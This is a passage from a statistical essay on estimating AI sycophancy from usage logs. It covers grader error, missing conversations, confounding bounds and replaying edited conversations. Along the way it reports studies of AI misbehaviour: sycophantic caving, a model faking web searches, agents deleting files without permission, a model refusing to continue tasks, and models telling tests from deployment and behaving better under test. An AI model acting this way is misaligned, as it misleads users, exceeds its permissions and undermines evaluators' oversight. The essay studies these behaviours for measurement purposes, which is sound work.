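The correction also needs a good estimate of f. Three errors in 94 pairs give a 95% interval for f of roughly 0.7% to 9%. At the top of that range, the corrected rate without pushback is zero and the risk ratio has no upper limit. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem with a dataset that had only three hand labels for estimating specificity. Three of its four corrected rates were negative.

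Estimates of rare behaviours are especially vulnerable to false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where one item in a thousand breaks the rules. A labelling model that wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable content would produce about as many false detections as true ones. A log study of a very rare refusal would have the same problem.

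### Errors that differ between groups

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when an analyst applies one set of error rates to two groups that need different ones. The groups were two language models' answers to the same exam questions. Fiedler measured the grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one of the two subjects studied, using shared error rates reversed the comparison, so the corrected estimate favoured the worse model with high confidence.

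The guidance grader could easily have different error rates in the two groups, because only after an objection must it judge whether Claude caved in or accepted a good argument. Suppose Claude is truly sycophantic in 9% of conversations of both kinds, and the grader catches all of these. To report 18% for conversations with pushback, it would have to flag a share f of the frank ones, where

0.09 + 0.91f = 0.18.

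The solution is f ≈ 9.9%. If the grader wrongly flagged 9.9% of the frank conversations with pushback and made no other mistakes, those errors would account for the whole gap. They would amount to about 530 conversations, or 1.4% of the guidance sample, so a grader with more than 98% accuracy could produce the entire finding by mistake.

Missed cases could also produce this gap. If Claude were sycophantic in 20% of both groups, and the grader caught 90% of the cases with pushback but only 45% of those without it, the log would again show 18% and 9%. Such a difference in detection is conceivable, since a sudden reversal is easier to spot than flattery that runs through a whole conversation.

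VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give a general limit based on two ratios: the grader's sensitivity with the exposure divided by its sensitivity without it, and the same ratio for its false-positive rate. If the exposure does not lower the outcome's true rate, the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the larger of these two ratios. Grader error can therefore explain away an observed risk ratio of 2 only if the grader is at least twice as likely to flag conversations with pushback as those without it, among either sycophantic conversations or frank ones.

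Graders can also mislabel the exposure. VanderWeele and Li discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru that linked depression during pregnancy to low social support. The women reported both at the same time, so depression may have changed how they described their support. Similarly, a grader that reads a whole conversation and sees Claude suddenly reverse itself may mistake the user's earlier mild question for an objection. Suppose sycophancy and pushback were unrelated, but the grader wrongly recorded pushback in 15% of the sycophantic conversations that had none. Those mistakes, only about 500 in total, would also produce the published rates.

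The analyst can prevent this error fairly easily by having the grader label the user's message before it sees Claude's reply. Hiding the objection from the grader when it grades the reply is harder, because the grader needs the objection to judge whether a change of mind was reasonable.

### Bounds when some labels are wrong

The grader's error rates are often unknown, but an analyst may be willing to assume an upper limit on the share of conversations it mislabeled. In 1995, Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out what an analyst can conclude from the data in that case. As Molinari explains, they distinguish contaminated data, in which errors are unrelated to the true values, from corrupted data, in which they may be related. Data labeled by a grader are probably corrupted, because borderline conversations are harder to label.

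If at most a share k of the labels in each group are wrong, the true rate can differ from the reported one by at most k in either direction. The true difference between the groups is therefore

(r₁ − r₀) − 2k at the lowest and (r₁ − r₀) + 2k at the highest,

as long as no rate falls below 0 or rises above 1.

| Largest share of wrong labels in each group | True rate with pushback | True rate without pushback | Difference |
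|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% to 19% | 8% to 10% | 7 to 11 points |
| 2% | 16% to 20% | 7% to 11% | 5 to 13 points |
| 4.5% | 13.5% to 22.5% | 4.5% to 13.5% | 0 to 18 points |

The breakdown point is 4.5%, but it would be 9% if errors were unrelated to whether a conversation was really sycophantic. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition of a breakdown point, as the level of contamination at which the data stop providing any information. Jörg Stoye later extended the idea to any claim an analyst wants to make.

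Hand-checking narrows these bounds quickly if the analyst chooses the right conversations. Only two kinds of error weaken the pushback claim: false alarms in conversations with pushback and missed cases in those without it. Suppose people reread 100 randomly chosen conversations with pushback that the grader called sycophantic, and find that 10 are frank. The 95% interval for the share of false alarms has an upper limit of 17.6%, so at least 14.8% of conversations with pushback are truly sycophantic. If they also reread 300 randomly chosen conversations without pushback that the grader called frank, and find that 3 are sycophantic, the interval for missed cases has an upper limit of 2.9%, so the true rate without pushback is at most 11.6%.

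A gap of at least 3.2 points remains, and establishing it required hand-labeling 400 of the 37,657 conversations. The calculation doesn't assume that the grader is equally accurate in both groups, because it uses a separate sample from each. An analyst who wants a best estimate as well as bounds can use methods like those in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which adjust the grader's results for the whole log by its average error in the hand-labeled sample.

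The checked conversations have to be typical of the log, and privacy rules make this difficult. Anthropic says it checked a small subset of the grader's results by hand, using conversations people had shared through the feedback button. People who press that button may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and the grader may be more or less accurate on their conversations than on others.

The reviewers also shouldn't see the grader's verdict before they label, because it can pull them towards agreement. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it. The grader in that study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 4 points too low. A reader who saw only that net error would underestimate how often individual labels were wrong.

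### Conversations that never reach the log

People delete conversations or opt out of data collection, and some businesses run models where the developer can't study the traffic. Suppose a share m of the conversations in each group is missing. We can fill these gaps with extreme values, as we did earlier for unseen potential outcomes. If Claude was frank in every missing conversation with pushback, the true rate in that group is (1 − m)r₁. If it was sycophantic in every missing conversation without pushback, the rate there is (1 − m)r₀ + m. Subtracting gives the lowest possible difference, and reversing the two cases gives the highest:

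lowest = (1 − m)(r₁ − r₀) − m

highest = (1 − m)(r₁ − r₀) + m.

*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses the same interval, which also comes from Horowitz and Manski, for a randomised trial with some unusable outcomes. With 5% of the guidance conversations missing, the difference would be between about 3.5 and 13.5 points. The lower end reaches zero when

m = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 + r₁ − r₀) = 0.09/1.09 ≈ 8.3%.

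Beyond that limit, an analyst can't tell from the log whether pushback is associated with more or less sycophancy. The limit hardly changes if the analyst knows only the total share of conversations that are missing, not how the missing conversations are split between the groups.

The share of conversations that must be missing before the sign could be lost depends on which group they come from. If the log contained every conversation with pushback, the sign could be lost once 9.9% of those without pushback were missing. If it contained every conversation without pushback, half of those with pushback would have to be missing. The thresholds differ because most conversations are frank, so adding sycophantic ones to a group changes its rate of sycophancy much more than adding frank ones.

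The breakdown point is only 8.3% because it allows for an extreme scenario. Among conversations without pushback, half of the sycophantic ones would be missing from the log, but none of the frank ones would be. Few people would delete conversations so selectively, especially since many users don't notice flattery. An analyst who assumes a limit on how selective deletion can be will get a much higher breakdown point.

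Blocked requests, which another model answers, are a more serious problem because a classifier selects them by content. Anthropic reports that, in a test on science and engineering tasks, safety classifiers flagged requests in 26% of Claude Fable 5's trials, compared with 4% of Opus 5's. A log of Fable's own answers to similar requests would therefore lack far more than 8.3% of the relevant cases, and the missing cases would be those closest to dangerous subjects. Relationship advice should rarely trigger these classifiers, so the guidance example is much less exposed to this problem.

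Summaries can also leave out logged conversations, because Anthropic's privacy tool drops small clusters. When Anthropic studied emotional tone for Claude Mythos 5, strong negative affect was rare enough to be dropped, so its absence from the published clusters doesn't mean it never occurred.

Missing conversations can bias a claim even when an analyst limits it to the conversations in the log. If users tend to delete arguments in which Claude stood firm, Claude will look more sycophantic in the remaining arguments than in the full set, and the comparison within the log will misrepresent the effect of pushback.

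### Task failure and negative affect

Some studies report only the cases in which the outcome occurred. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 1.7% of claude.ai conversations with existing models had negative affect, and that 97% of these involved task failure combined with criticism from the user. To tell whether failure and criticism make Claude's responses negative, we also need to know how common they are when affect isn't negative.

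Let q be the share of all conversations with both failure and criticism. The rate of negative affect is 0.97 × 1.7%/q in these conversations and 0.03 × 1.7%/(1 − q) in the rest, so the risk ratio is

(0.97/0.03) × (1 − q)/q.

| Conversations with failure and criticism | Negative affect in these | Negative affect in the rest | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 0.05% | 614 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.10% | 32 |
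| 90% | 1.8% | 0.51% | 3.6 |

The association is positive unless failure and criticism occur in at least 97% of conversations, which is implausible. According to the card, about 38% of all conversations had positive affect because Claude had successfully helped with a task. If none of these also contained a failure that the user criticised, q is at most 62% and the risk ratio is at least 20. Because of rounding, the share reported as 97% could be anywhere from 96.5% to 97.5%, which would put the ratio at 5% prevalence between about 520 and 740.

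Even substantial confounding would not fully explain a ratio of 20, but label errors might. The affect monitor is a language model, and it might label a routine apology to an angry user as distress. If 5% of conversations involve failure and criticism, the monitor would have to make this mistake in about a third of them to produce almost the whole association. If 50% do, an error rate of about 3% would be enough. How accurate the monitor needs to be therefore also depends on this prevalence, which is missing.

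The affect monitor also missed some cases. Several people using Mythos Preview internally told Anthropic that the model had given up on a task. It had said that the task was too difficult and that it didn't want to continue, and it kept refusing after several further exchanges. Anthropic thinks these episodes may be more than isolated incidents.

We don't know whether such episodes occur on claude.ai or should count as negative affect. But if they made up another 0.5% of conversations and occurred without user criticism, the 97% would fall to 75%. At 50% prevalence, the risk ratio would drop from 32 to 3. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that screened AI agents for defects and detected only about a fifth of the known types. It concludes that when sensitivity is this low, a reported rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate.

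Measured affect can also change while the model stays the same. In July 2026, Anthropic reported positive affect in 51.4% of claude.ai conversations with Opus 5. Its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave 26.4% for Opus 5 and 24.0% for the new model. Comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Mythos 5.1 would suggest that positive affect had halved between models, although the September figures for the two models were nearly equal. The July figures came from tests before release and the September figure for Opus 5 from ordinary traffic, so the users, the tasks or the grading may have differed.

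### Combining these errors with confounding

Analysts usually check one source of error at a time. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, show that a claim can pass every separate check and still fail when the errors occur together. They prove that

observed risk ratio / causal risk ratio ≤ label factor × selection factor × confounding factor.

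The label factor is VanderWeele and Li's limit on how unevenly the grader errs. The confounding factor is the bounding factor ab/(a + b − 1) from the E-value calculation. The selection factor, which covers missing conversations, is the product of two terms of the same form, one for each exposure group.

Suppose an analyst of the pushback data thinks that a and b are at most 2. Confounding alone could then reduce the risk ratio from 2 to 1.5. Grader error alone could reduce it to 1.25, if the grader is at most 1.6 times as likely to make a false accusation when there is pushback. Neither bias could explain the whole doubling by itself, but together they multiply to 1.33 × 1.6 ≈ 2.13, which is enough to explain it.

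The same approach gives an E-value for several errors at once. If the label factor, a and b all equal x, they can explain a risk ratio of 2 once

x³ / (2x − 1) = 2,

which gives x ≈ 1.68. With confounding alone, the E-value was 3.41. Adding missing conversations lowers the figure to about 1.46. Smith and colleagues don't expect the errors to be equally strong in practice, and they recommend using the bound with realistic values for each.

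In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, mothers who took vitamins during pregnancy had about half the usual risk of having a child with leukaemia (risk ratio 0.51). An earlier analysis had found that mistakes in recalling vitamin use made little difference. Smith and colleagues assumed that mothers of sick children recalled their vitamin use differently from other mothers, and added modest confounding by healthy habits. In the worst case, the risk ratio became 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56.

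For yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can also correct for the errors one by one, starting with the last to occur. Users choose what to write, their conversations enter the log, and then a model labels them, so the analyst should adjust for label errors first, then for missing conversations, and then for confounding. With 1% of labels wrong in each group, the least favourable rates are 17% and 10%. With 2% of conversations also missing, they become 0.98 × 17% ≈ 16.7% and 0.98 × 10% + 2% = 11.8%. The remaining risk ratio of 1.41 is also the new breakdown point for lambda, the limit on confounding in Tan's model.

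| Wrong labels | Missing conversations | Breakdown point for lambda | E-value for remaining confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.00 | 3.41 |
| 1% | None | 1.70 | 2.79 |
| None | 2% | 1.63 | 2.64 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.41 | 2.17 |
| 2% | 4% | 1.05 | 1.30 |

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* is named after boundaries of this kind, which show the combinations of assumptions under which a claim still holds. They are more useful than a single breakdown point when readers disagree about which error is worse.

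These figures can be too pessimistic because they assume that every error favours the claim. Some errors may count against the claim, such as arguments provoked by frank first answers or a false-positive rate that is the same in both groups. The errors can also share a cause. One-sided stories may make users argue more, make Claude more agreeable and make the grader more likely to misjudge the reply. Smith and colleagues note that label errors can depend on the hidden factor in this way, but the bounds above don't cover this case. An analyst who suspects it should check one-sided and balanced conversations separately by hand.

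## Re-running and editing logged conversations

The log doesn't show how Claude would have answered in the same conversation if the user had acted differently, and the bounds in the earlier sections all deal with this gap. In medicine, the gap is permanent, because a doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot go back and withhold it, and any other patient is a different person. A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next except what the software puts back into its input, so an analyst who has the full input can remove the user's objection, run the model on the edited conversation and read the new answer.

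Replay means feeding a logged conversation to a model again, unchanged or edited, and recording its new response. It can measure m₀, the rate of sycophancy that conversations with pushback would have had without it. Once m₀ is known, the observed ratio splits into two parts:

r₁/r₀ = (r₁/m₀) × (m₀/r₀).

The first part is the effect of pushback in the conversations that had it, and the second is confounding. Suppose Claude is still sycophantic in 14% of these conversations after the analyst removes the objections. The published ratio of 2 would then be the product of an effect of 1.29 and confounding of 1.56. The analyst would not need to guess how strong the hidden user factors were, or even name them.

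### A procedure for pushback

1. Sample conversations in which the second user message is an objection, and others in which it isn't, with no more than one from each user. Cut each conversation off after that message.
2. Make an edited copy of each conversation in which only the pushback differs.
3. Run both copies several times on the same model, with the original system prompt, memory and settings.
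4. Have a grader label every new reply on a criterion that applies with or without a challenge.
5. Subtract the two rates within each conversation and average the differences.

Re-running the unedited copy shows whether the replay reproduces the log, which already contains a reply to compare against. If 18% of the logged replies were sycophantic and only 10% of the replayed ones are, something is probably missing from the input, and the results for the edited copies are unreliable too.

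The analyst can't delete the user's whole message, because the model would have nothing to respond to. The effect that the replay measures depends on which edit the analyst makes.

| Edit to the user's message | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Delete the objection but keep any new facts | The effect of objecting alone, where users objected |
| Replace the whole message with a neutral follow-up question | The effect of pushback as people practise it, including one-sided detail |
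| Insert an objection from a similar conversation | The effect of pushback where users did not object |

The third edit measures m₁, the unknown that widened the worst-case bounds the most. It is also the most artificial edit, because an objection taken from another conversation may not fit what Claude has just said.

With 1,000 conversations and one reply to each copy, rates of 18% and 9% would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the difference. If the analyst only wants the average effect, a fixed number of replies is better spread over many conversations than concentrated in a few. Repeated draws from the same conversation help identify the conversations in which pushback matters.

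*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), applies this kind of editing to ordinary requests. Their automated system looks for unexpected responses to prompts, which are mostly real ones from WildChat, then edits the prompt and draws 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. An investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

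Karvonen and colleagues warn that an edit can change several things at once and so be confounded too. Some behaviours are also unstable. For example, minor rewording can change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. An analyst can measure this instability by making edits that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing the user's first message, and seeing how much the behaviour's rate changes.

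Replay also works with messages from a study's own participants. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the researchers first found correlations between how people and an assistant spoke to each other during a game. To test for causation, they had a model rewrite single participant messages while keeping the earlier conversation, the state of the game and the assistant fixed. They then checked whether the assistant's reply to each version contained a particular kind of statement. The effects appeared in four assistant models from three providers. The researchers used McNemar's test, the test of discordant pairs that Rosenbaum's method adapts. Gamma is 1 by design because the two messages in each pair have the same user and history.

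### Different objections have different effects

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the closest model for the pushback procedure. They ran about 760,000 replays on 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer already given, and a final user message with a line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the line of pushback and was otherwise identical. The effect of a line was

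Δ = average over questions of (share of answers that changed with the line − share that changed in the control).

The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On one set of arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. Counting every change as sycophancy would wrongly attribute these changes to the user's objection.

The main experiment used 240 short moral scenarios. Some lines of pushback stated the opposite opinion, and others challenged the answer without stating one.

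| Model | Change after a fairly confident opposing opinion | Change after a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so a model that "gives in under pressure" by one measure may be among the firmest by the other. To check the guidance claim, an analyst should use the objections people wrote, in their original proportions, because a stock phrase such as "Are you sure?" could give a very different result.

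The effects also depended on how settled the model's view was. Huang and Zhang had each model answer every scenario 21 times beforehand. Across ten of the models, an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's answers had been divided than on those where they had been unanimous. If users mostly object in close cases, removing their objections will have a larger effect than inserting objections elsewhere.

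The settings of a replay matter as well. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested pushback on questions with correct answers. When the replies of three Qwen setups could be at most 96 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), pushback left accuracy unchanged or reduced it by up to 2.6 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, pushback raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, c the share of wrong answers that pushback corrects and k the share of right answers that the model abandons, the change in accuracy is

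c(1 − a) − ka.

Pushback improves accuracy when a, the share of first answers that are correct, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it makes the model abandon. If c is 30% and k is 10%, pushback helps as long as fewer than 75% of first answers are correct. An analyst who limits replies to a few words to save money could find that a model gives in to pushback when the deployed version would have reconsidered and improved its answer.

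### Measuring a suspected factor

Replay can also test a suspected confounder. Suppose a critic thinks one-sided stories explain the doubling. The analyst rewrites one-sided openings to include the other person's view, leaves the objection in place and compares the new replies with the originals. The ratio of their sycophancy rates estimates b, the term in the bounding factor for the confounder's association with sycophancy. The analyst then has to assume only a, the confounder's association with pushback.

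This can settle the question even if a is unknown, because the bounding factor ab/(a + b − 1) can't exceed b, however large a is. If the edit showed that one-sided stories multiply sycophancy by 1.5, they could reduce the ratio of 2 to no less than 1.33. If the analyst also assumed that a is at most 3, the lower limit would rise to about 1.56.

The same replay gives the factor's impact in percentage points, which an omitted-variable calculation needs. If one-sidedness raises the rate by 10 points, it would have to be 90 points more common in conversations with pushback to explain the whole 9-point difference. Measuring the impact is better than benchmarking against coded features, because the analyst doesn't have to argue that the strength of topic or language is a fair guide to the strength of another factor.

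The analyst should make the edit in conversations with and without an objection and use the larger ratio, since b is a maximum over the two groups. The average effect of an edit can be smaller than the largest difference between two kinds of story. A balanced rewrite may also be longer or calmer than the original, so a second rewrite that changes only length and tone is a useful check.

Edits of this kind are especially helpful for claims about topics. The analyst can't change only the topic of a conversation, but can test whether one-sided accounts explain the relationship gap. By Cornfield's condition, they can explain the whole gap only if they multiply the rate of sycophancy by at least 3.67. If rewriting the accounts to be balanced lowered the rate in relationship conversations only from 25% to 15%, a ratio of 1.67, one-sidedness could not explain the whole gap.

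### How much one sentence can change

Framing experiments show how large such effects can be. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports asking its models to choose between two situations. In one, the company makes a change to the model's circumstances that Mythos Preview had suggested, which the card calls a welfare intervention. In the other, the model gives a user minor help, such as saving them several hours of work.

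| Framing of the question | Claude Opus 4.6 chose the intervention | Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 47% | 40% |
| Question said to come from the model welfare team | 80% | 45% |
| Note that training may make models undervalue their own welfare | 90% | 57% |

The options were the same each time. For Opus 4.6, mentioning the welfare team multiplied the rate by 1.7, and the note about training multiplied it by 1.9. If a usage log mixed questions with and without such a note, the note could create a false risk ratio of up to 1.9 between two groups of conversations. For how often the model chose to help the user, the ratio would be 5.3, because that rate falls from 53% to 10%.

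The card gives two different rates for Mythos Preview under the welfare-team framing, 83% in one place and 91% in another. The second place lists 83% as the rate for the note about training. That is lower than the 90% Opus 4.6 scored with the note, which contradicts the card's statement that every framing put the models in the same order. Swapping the two figures in the second place would resolve the conflict, but Anthropic has not said that they were swapped.

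Rankings appear to depend less on wording than rates do. A claim that a model prefers one task to another may therefore hold when the instructions are reworded, even if a claim about how often it chooses that task does not. When Anthropic reworded the instructions for choosing between tasks, Mythos Preview's rankings under most versions correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89. The exception was a version that asked which task was most helpful, whose ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences.

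### Giving two models the same conversations

Unedited replay can compare models without confounding from users' choice of model, since every model answers the same conversations. OpenAI uses it to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user messages from an existing model's ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

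Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well overall as the simulation, because many of the rates hardly changed.

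The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real traffic had to come from the replay setup. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2. With a perfect replay setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so differences between the old and new conversations mattered much less than the accuracy of the replay.

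Outside researchers don't have this traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of 19 types of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. For the three newest models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is fairly good given that the conversations were two to three years old and the rates ranged from common to extremely rare. But for the six categories most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

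A threefold error is too large to distinguish a 9% sycophancy rate from an 18% one. An edited replay of public conversations could still help estimate the ratio between the rates, because both copies come from the same conversations and an error that multiplies both rates equally cancels out. The error would not cancel if pushback had a different effect on WildChat's users than on people who ask Claude for guidance.

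### Choosing conversations that went wrong

The guidance study's stress test of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview was also a replay, limited to conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Anthropic had the new models read part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier answers, a technique called prefilling. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate was half that of Opus 4.6. The test doesn't measure the effect of pushback because Anthropic didn't remove the objections from the conversations.

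Selecting conversations by their outcome can make a model seem to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a sycophantic answer in each of 1,000 similar conversations. About 100 of its answers will be sycophantic. If the analyst replays those 100 conversations with the same model, only about 10 of the new answers will be sycophantic, and sycophancy will seem to have fallen by 90%. A fair test of a newer model must therefore replay the conversations with the older model too, and compare the new answers from both.

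A related test of coding work shows how large this drop can be. Anthropic took records of internal sessions in which Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that action, and had both models continue. Even at these points, each model's rate of destructive actions was below 50%. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions.

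### Another model's words

That result points to a general problem with replay. When a model has to continue a transcript containing another model's answers, it is in a situation that its own answers might never have led to. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, measured how much this can matter. They gave models the option to leave a conversation and replayed real ones from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection. Three models responded to every user message, with the earlier messages in view. They left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how it could leave.

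Most of those transcripts contained answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see whether this affected the result, Ensign and colleagues used a separate set of invented requests and placed other models' answers in the conversation before asking whether the model wanted to leave. This raised the rate of leaving by up to four times. One reason may be that GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, which tended to make other models leave, but GPT-3.5's answers were varied and had a similar effect. Imitation doesn't fully explain the increase either, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seldom left conversations themselves.

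About 22% of the exits that models chose when asked directly were also false positives. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate real exit rates of 0.06% to 7%. The logged conversations were also not all independent, since 728 of those that models left were about the same odd subject and probably came from one user.

For the pushback claim, the safest approach is to replay conversations with the model that originally produced them. If that isn't possible, the analyst can have the new model write its own first answer and then add the user's objection. The new model is then responding to pushback on its own answer, but the user may be objecting to something it didn't say. This approach works best for general objections that would make sense after almost any answer.

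### When users rate the answers

So far the outcome has been something a grader can find in the model's reply. If the outcome is a user's rating, replay can produce the reply but not the rating. Jin and Syrgkanis study this problem for a different exposure, the user's choice of model. People who like concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its answers more highly than other users would, so ratings in a log will overstate how well that model would do across all users.

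Their method combines three sources of data:

- a large usage log, in which users chose their own models
- a small experiment, in which the company assigned models at random and users rated the answers
- a simulator, which has any model answer any logged request.

Let r*(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment when the request is x and the answer is m. Their theorem states that the average rating model a would receive for request x is

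q(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over the answers M that the simulator draws from model a.

The simulator produces the answers, which the experiment provides an unbiased way to score. The log isn't needed to identify the result and can only make the estimates more precise.

The theorem rests on five assumptions. The experiment must assign models at random. The simulator must produce the same range of answers as the deployed model, and the experiment must cover that range. Users must rate a given answer the same way in every setting. Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits must not affect the answer. The requests in the experiment must be typical of those the analyst cares about.

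Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log in two benchmarks, one on summarising news articles and one on fixing software. In the first, a method that pooled the log and the experiment had the best average rank over 48 settings. With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 from the experiment, its average loss from recommending the wrong model was 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 without the log. With 200 experimental ratings, ignoring the log was slightly better, with a loss of 0.0121. In the software benchmark, the best method depended on how much the score rewarded fixes that worked. The researchers created both the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling the same pool of answers, so the benchmarks compare estimation methods and don't test the theorem.

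The fourth assumption excludes conversations with several turns. The pushback procedure avoids this by treating everything up to the objection as the request and studying only the next reply. It also doesn't need the randomised experiment, since a grader can score that reply from the text. However, replay will reproduce any mistakes the grader makes.

### Forced choices between tasks

Researchers can also ask models to choose between tasks instead of using logs. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them carry out the one they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, and were more likely to choose the short one for tedious work such as alphabetical sorting than for creative work. Two other experiments offered pairs of questions to answer and pairs of professional tasks. Several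 models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position, so the researchers randomised the order and adjusted for the bias.

All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A usage log could hardly show this, because users don't normally let the model choose which question to answer. The guidance figures describe how frank Claude is once someone has asked, which is a different disposition.

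As in Anthropic's task tournament, hidden user factors can't distort the results, but unlabelled features of the text still can. Wang and colleagues compared questions with unwelcome answers to different questions, and adjusted for only 15 labelled features. To isolate one feature, they would have had to edit only that feature within the same question, as in an edited replay.

A forced choice can also make a weak preference look definite. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". On abstract questions, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. The paper then compared each model's stated ranking of the values with its choices in realistic dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers only on the abstract questions raised the correlation for Llama 3.1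 405B from about 0.2 to 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas too lowered the correlations for many models to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

Replay doesn't force a choice, and it keeps the situations that people really bring to the model.

### When bounds are still necessary

Logged conversations can be re-run only while the model that produced them is still available, and companies retire old models. Re-running the conversations on a successor shows only how the successor behaves. For a claim about a retired model, the log may be the only evidence left, in which case the analyst has to go back to bounding how much hidden confounding could change the result.

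If the log omits the system prompt, the memory profile or the text of an attached file, both copies of the replayed conversation lack it too, so the measured effect may apply only to conversations without that context. Researchers without access to the private log can only replay public conversations or calculate bounds from published rates.

Later turns are harder to recover. Once an edit changes Claude's answer, the user's next message may no longer make sense, so the replay has to stop or continue with simulated user messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their predictions, but they were estimating overall rates, not the effect of an exposure over a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with human users, sycophancy by the user and by the model reinforced each other from turn to turn.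 With simulated users, this feedback partly reversed, and the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulated continuation could therefore give the wrong sign for the long-term effect of pushback.

Agentic tasks also depend on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original session. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) deals with this by holding the earlier steps fixed, editing only the model's input at one decision and comparing its next actions. Re-running the whole task would take a lot of computation, and later steps could diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

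A more ambitious solution is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the simulator got access to a set of resources that few outside researchers could assemble: the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

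Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a replay as a test. This problem seems fairly small for ordinary chat replays. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Reproduced agentic tasks may be easier to spot. External testers working with Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview could tell real deployment sessions from reproductions with 78% accuracy. If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, replays will understate its failures, however many are run.

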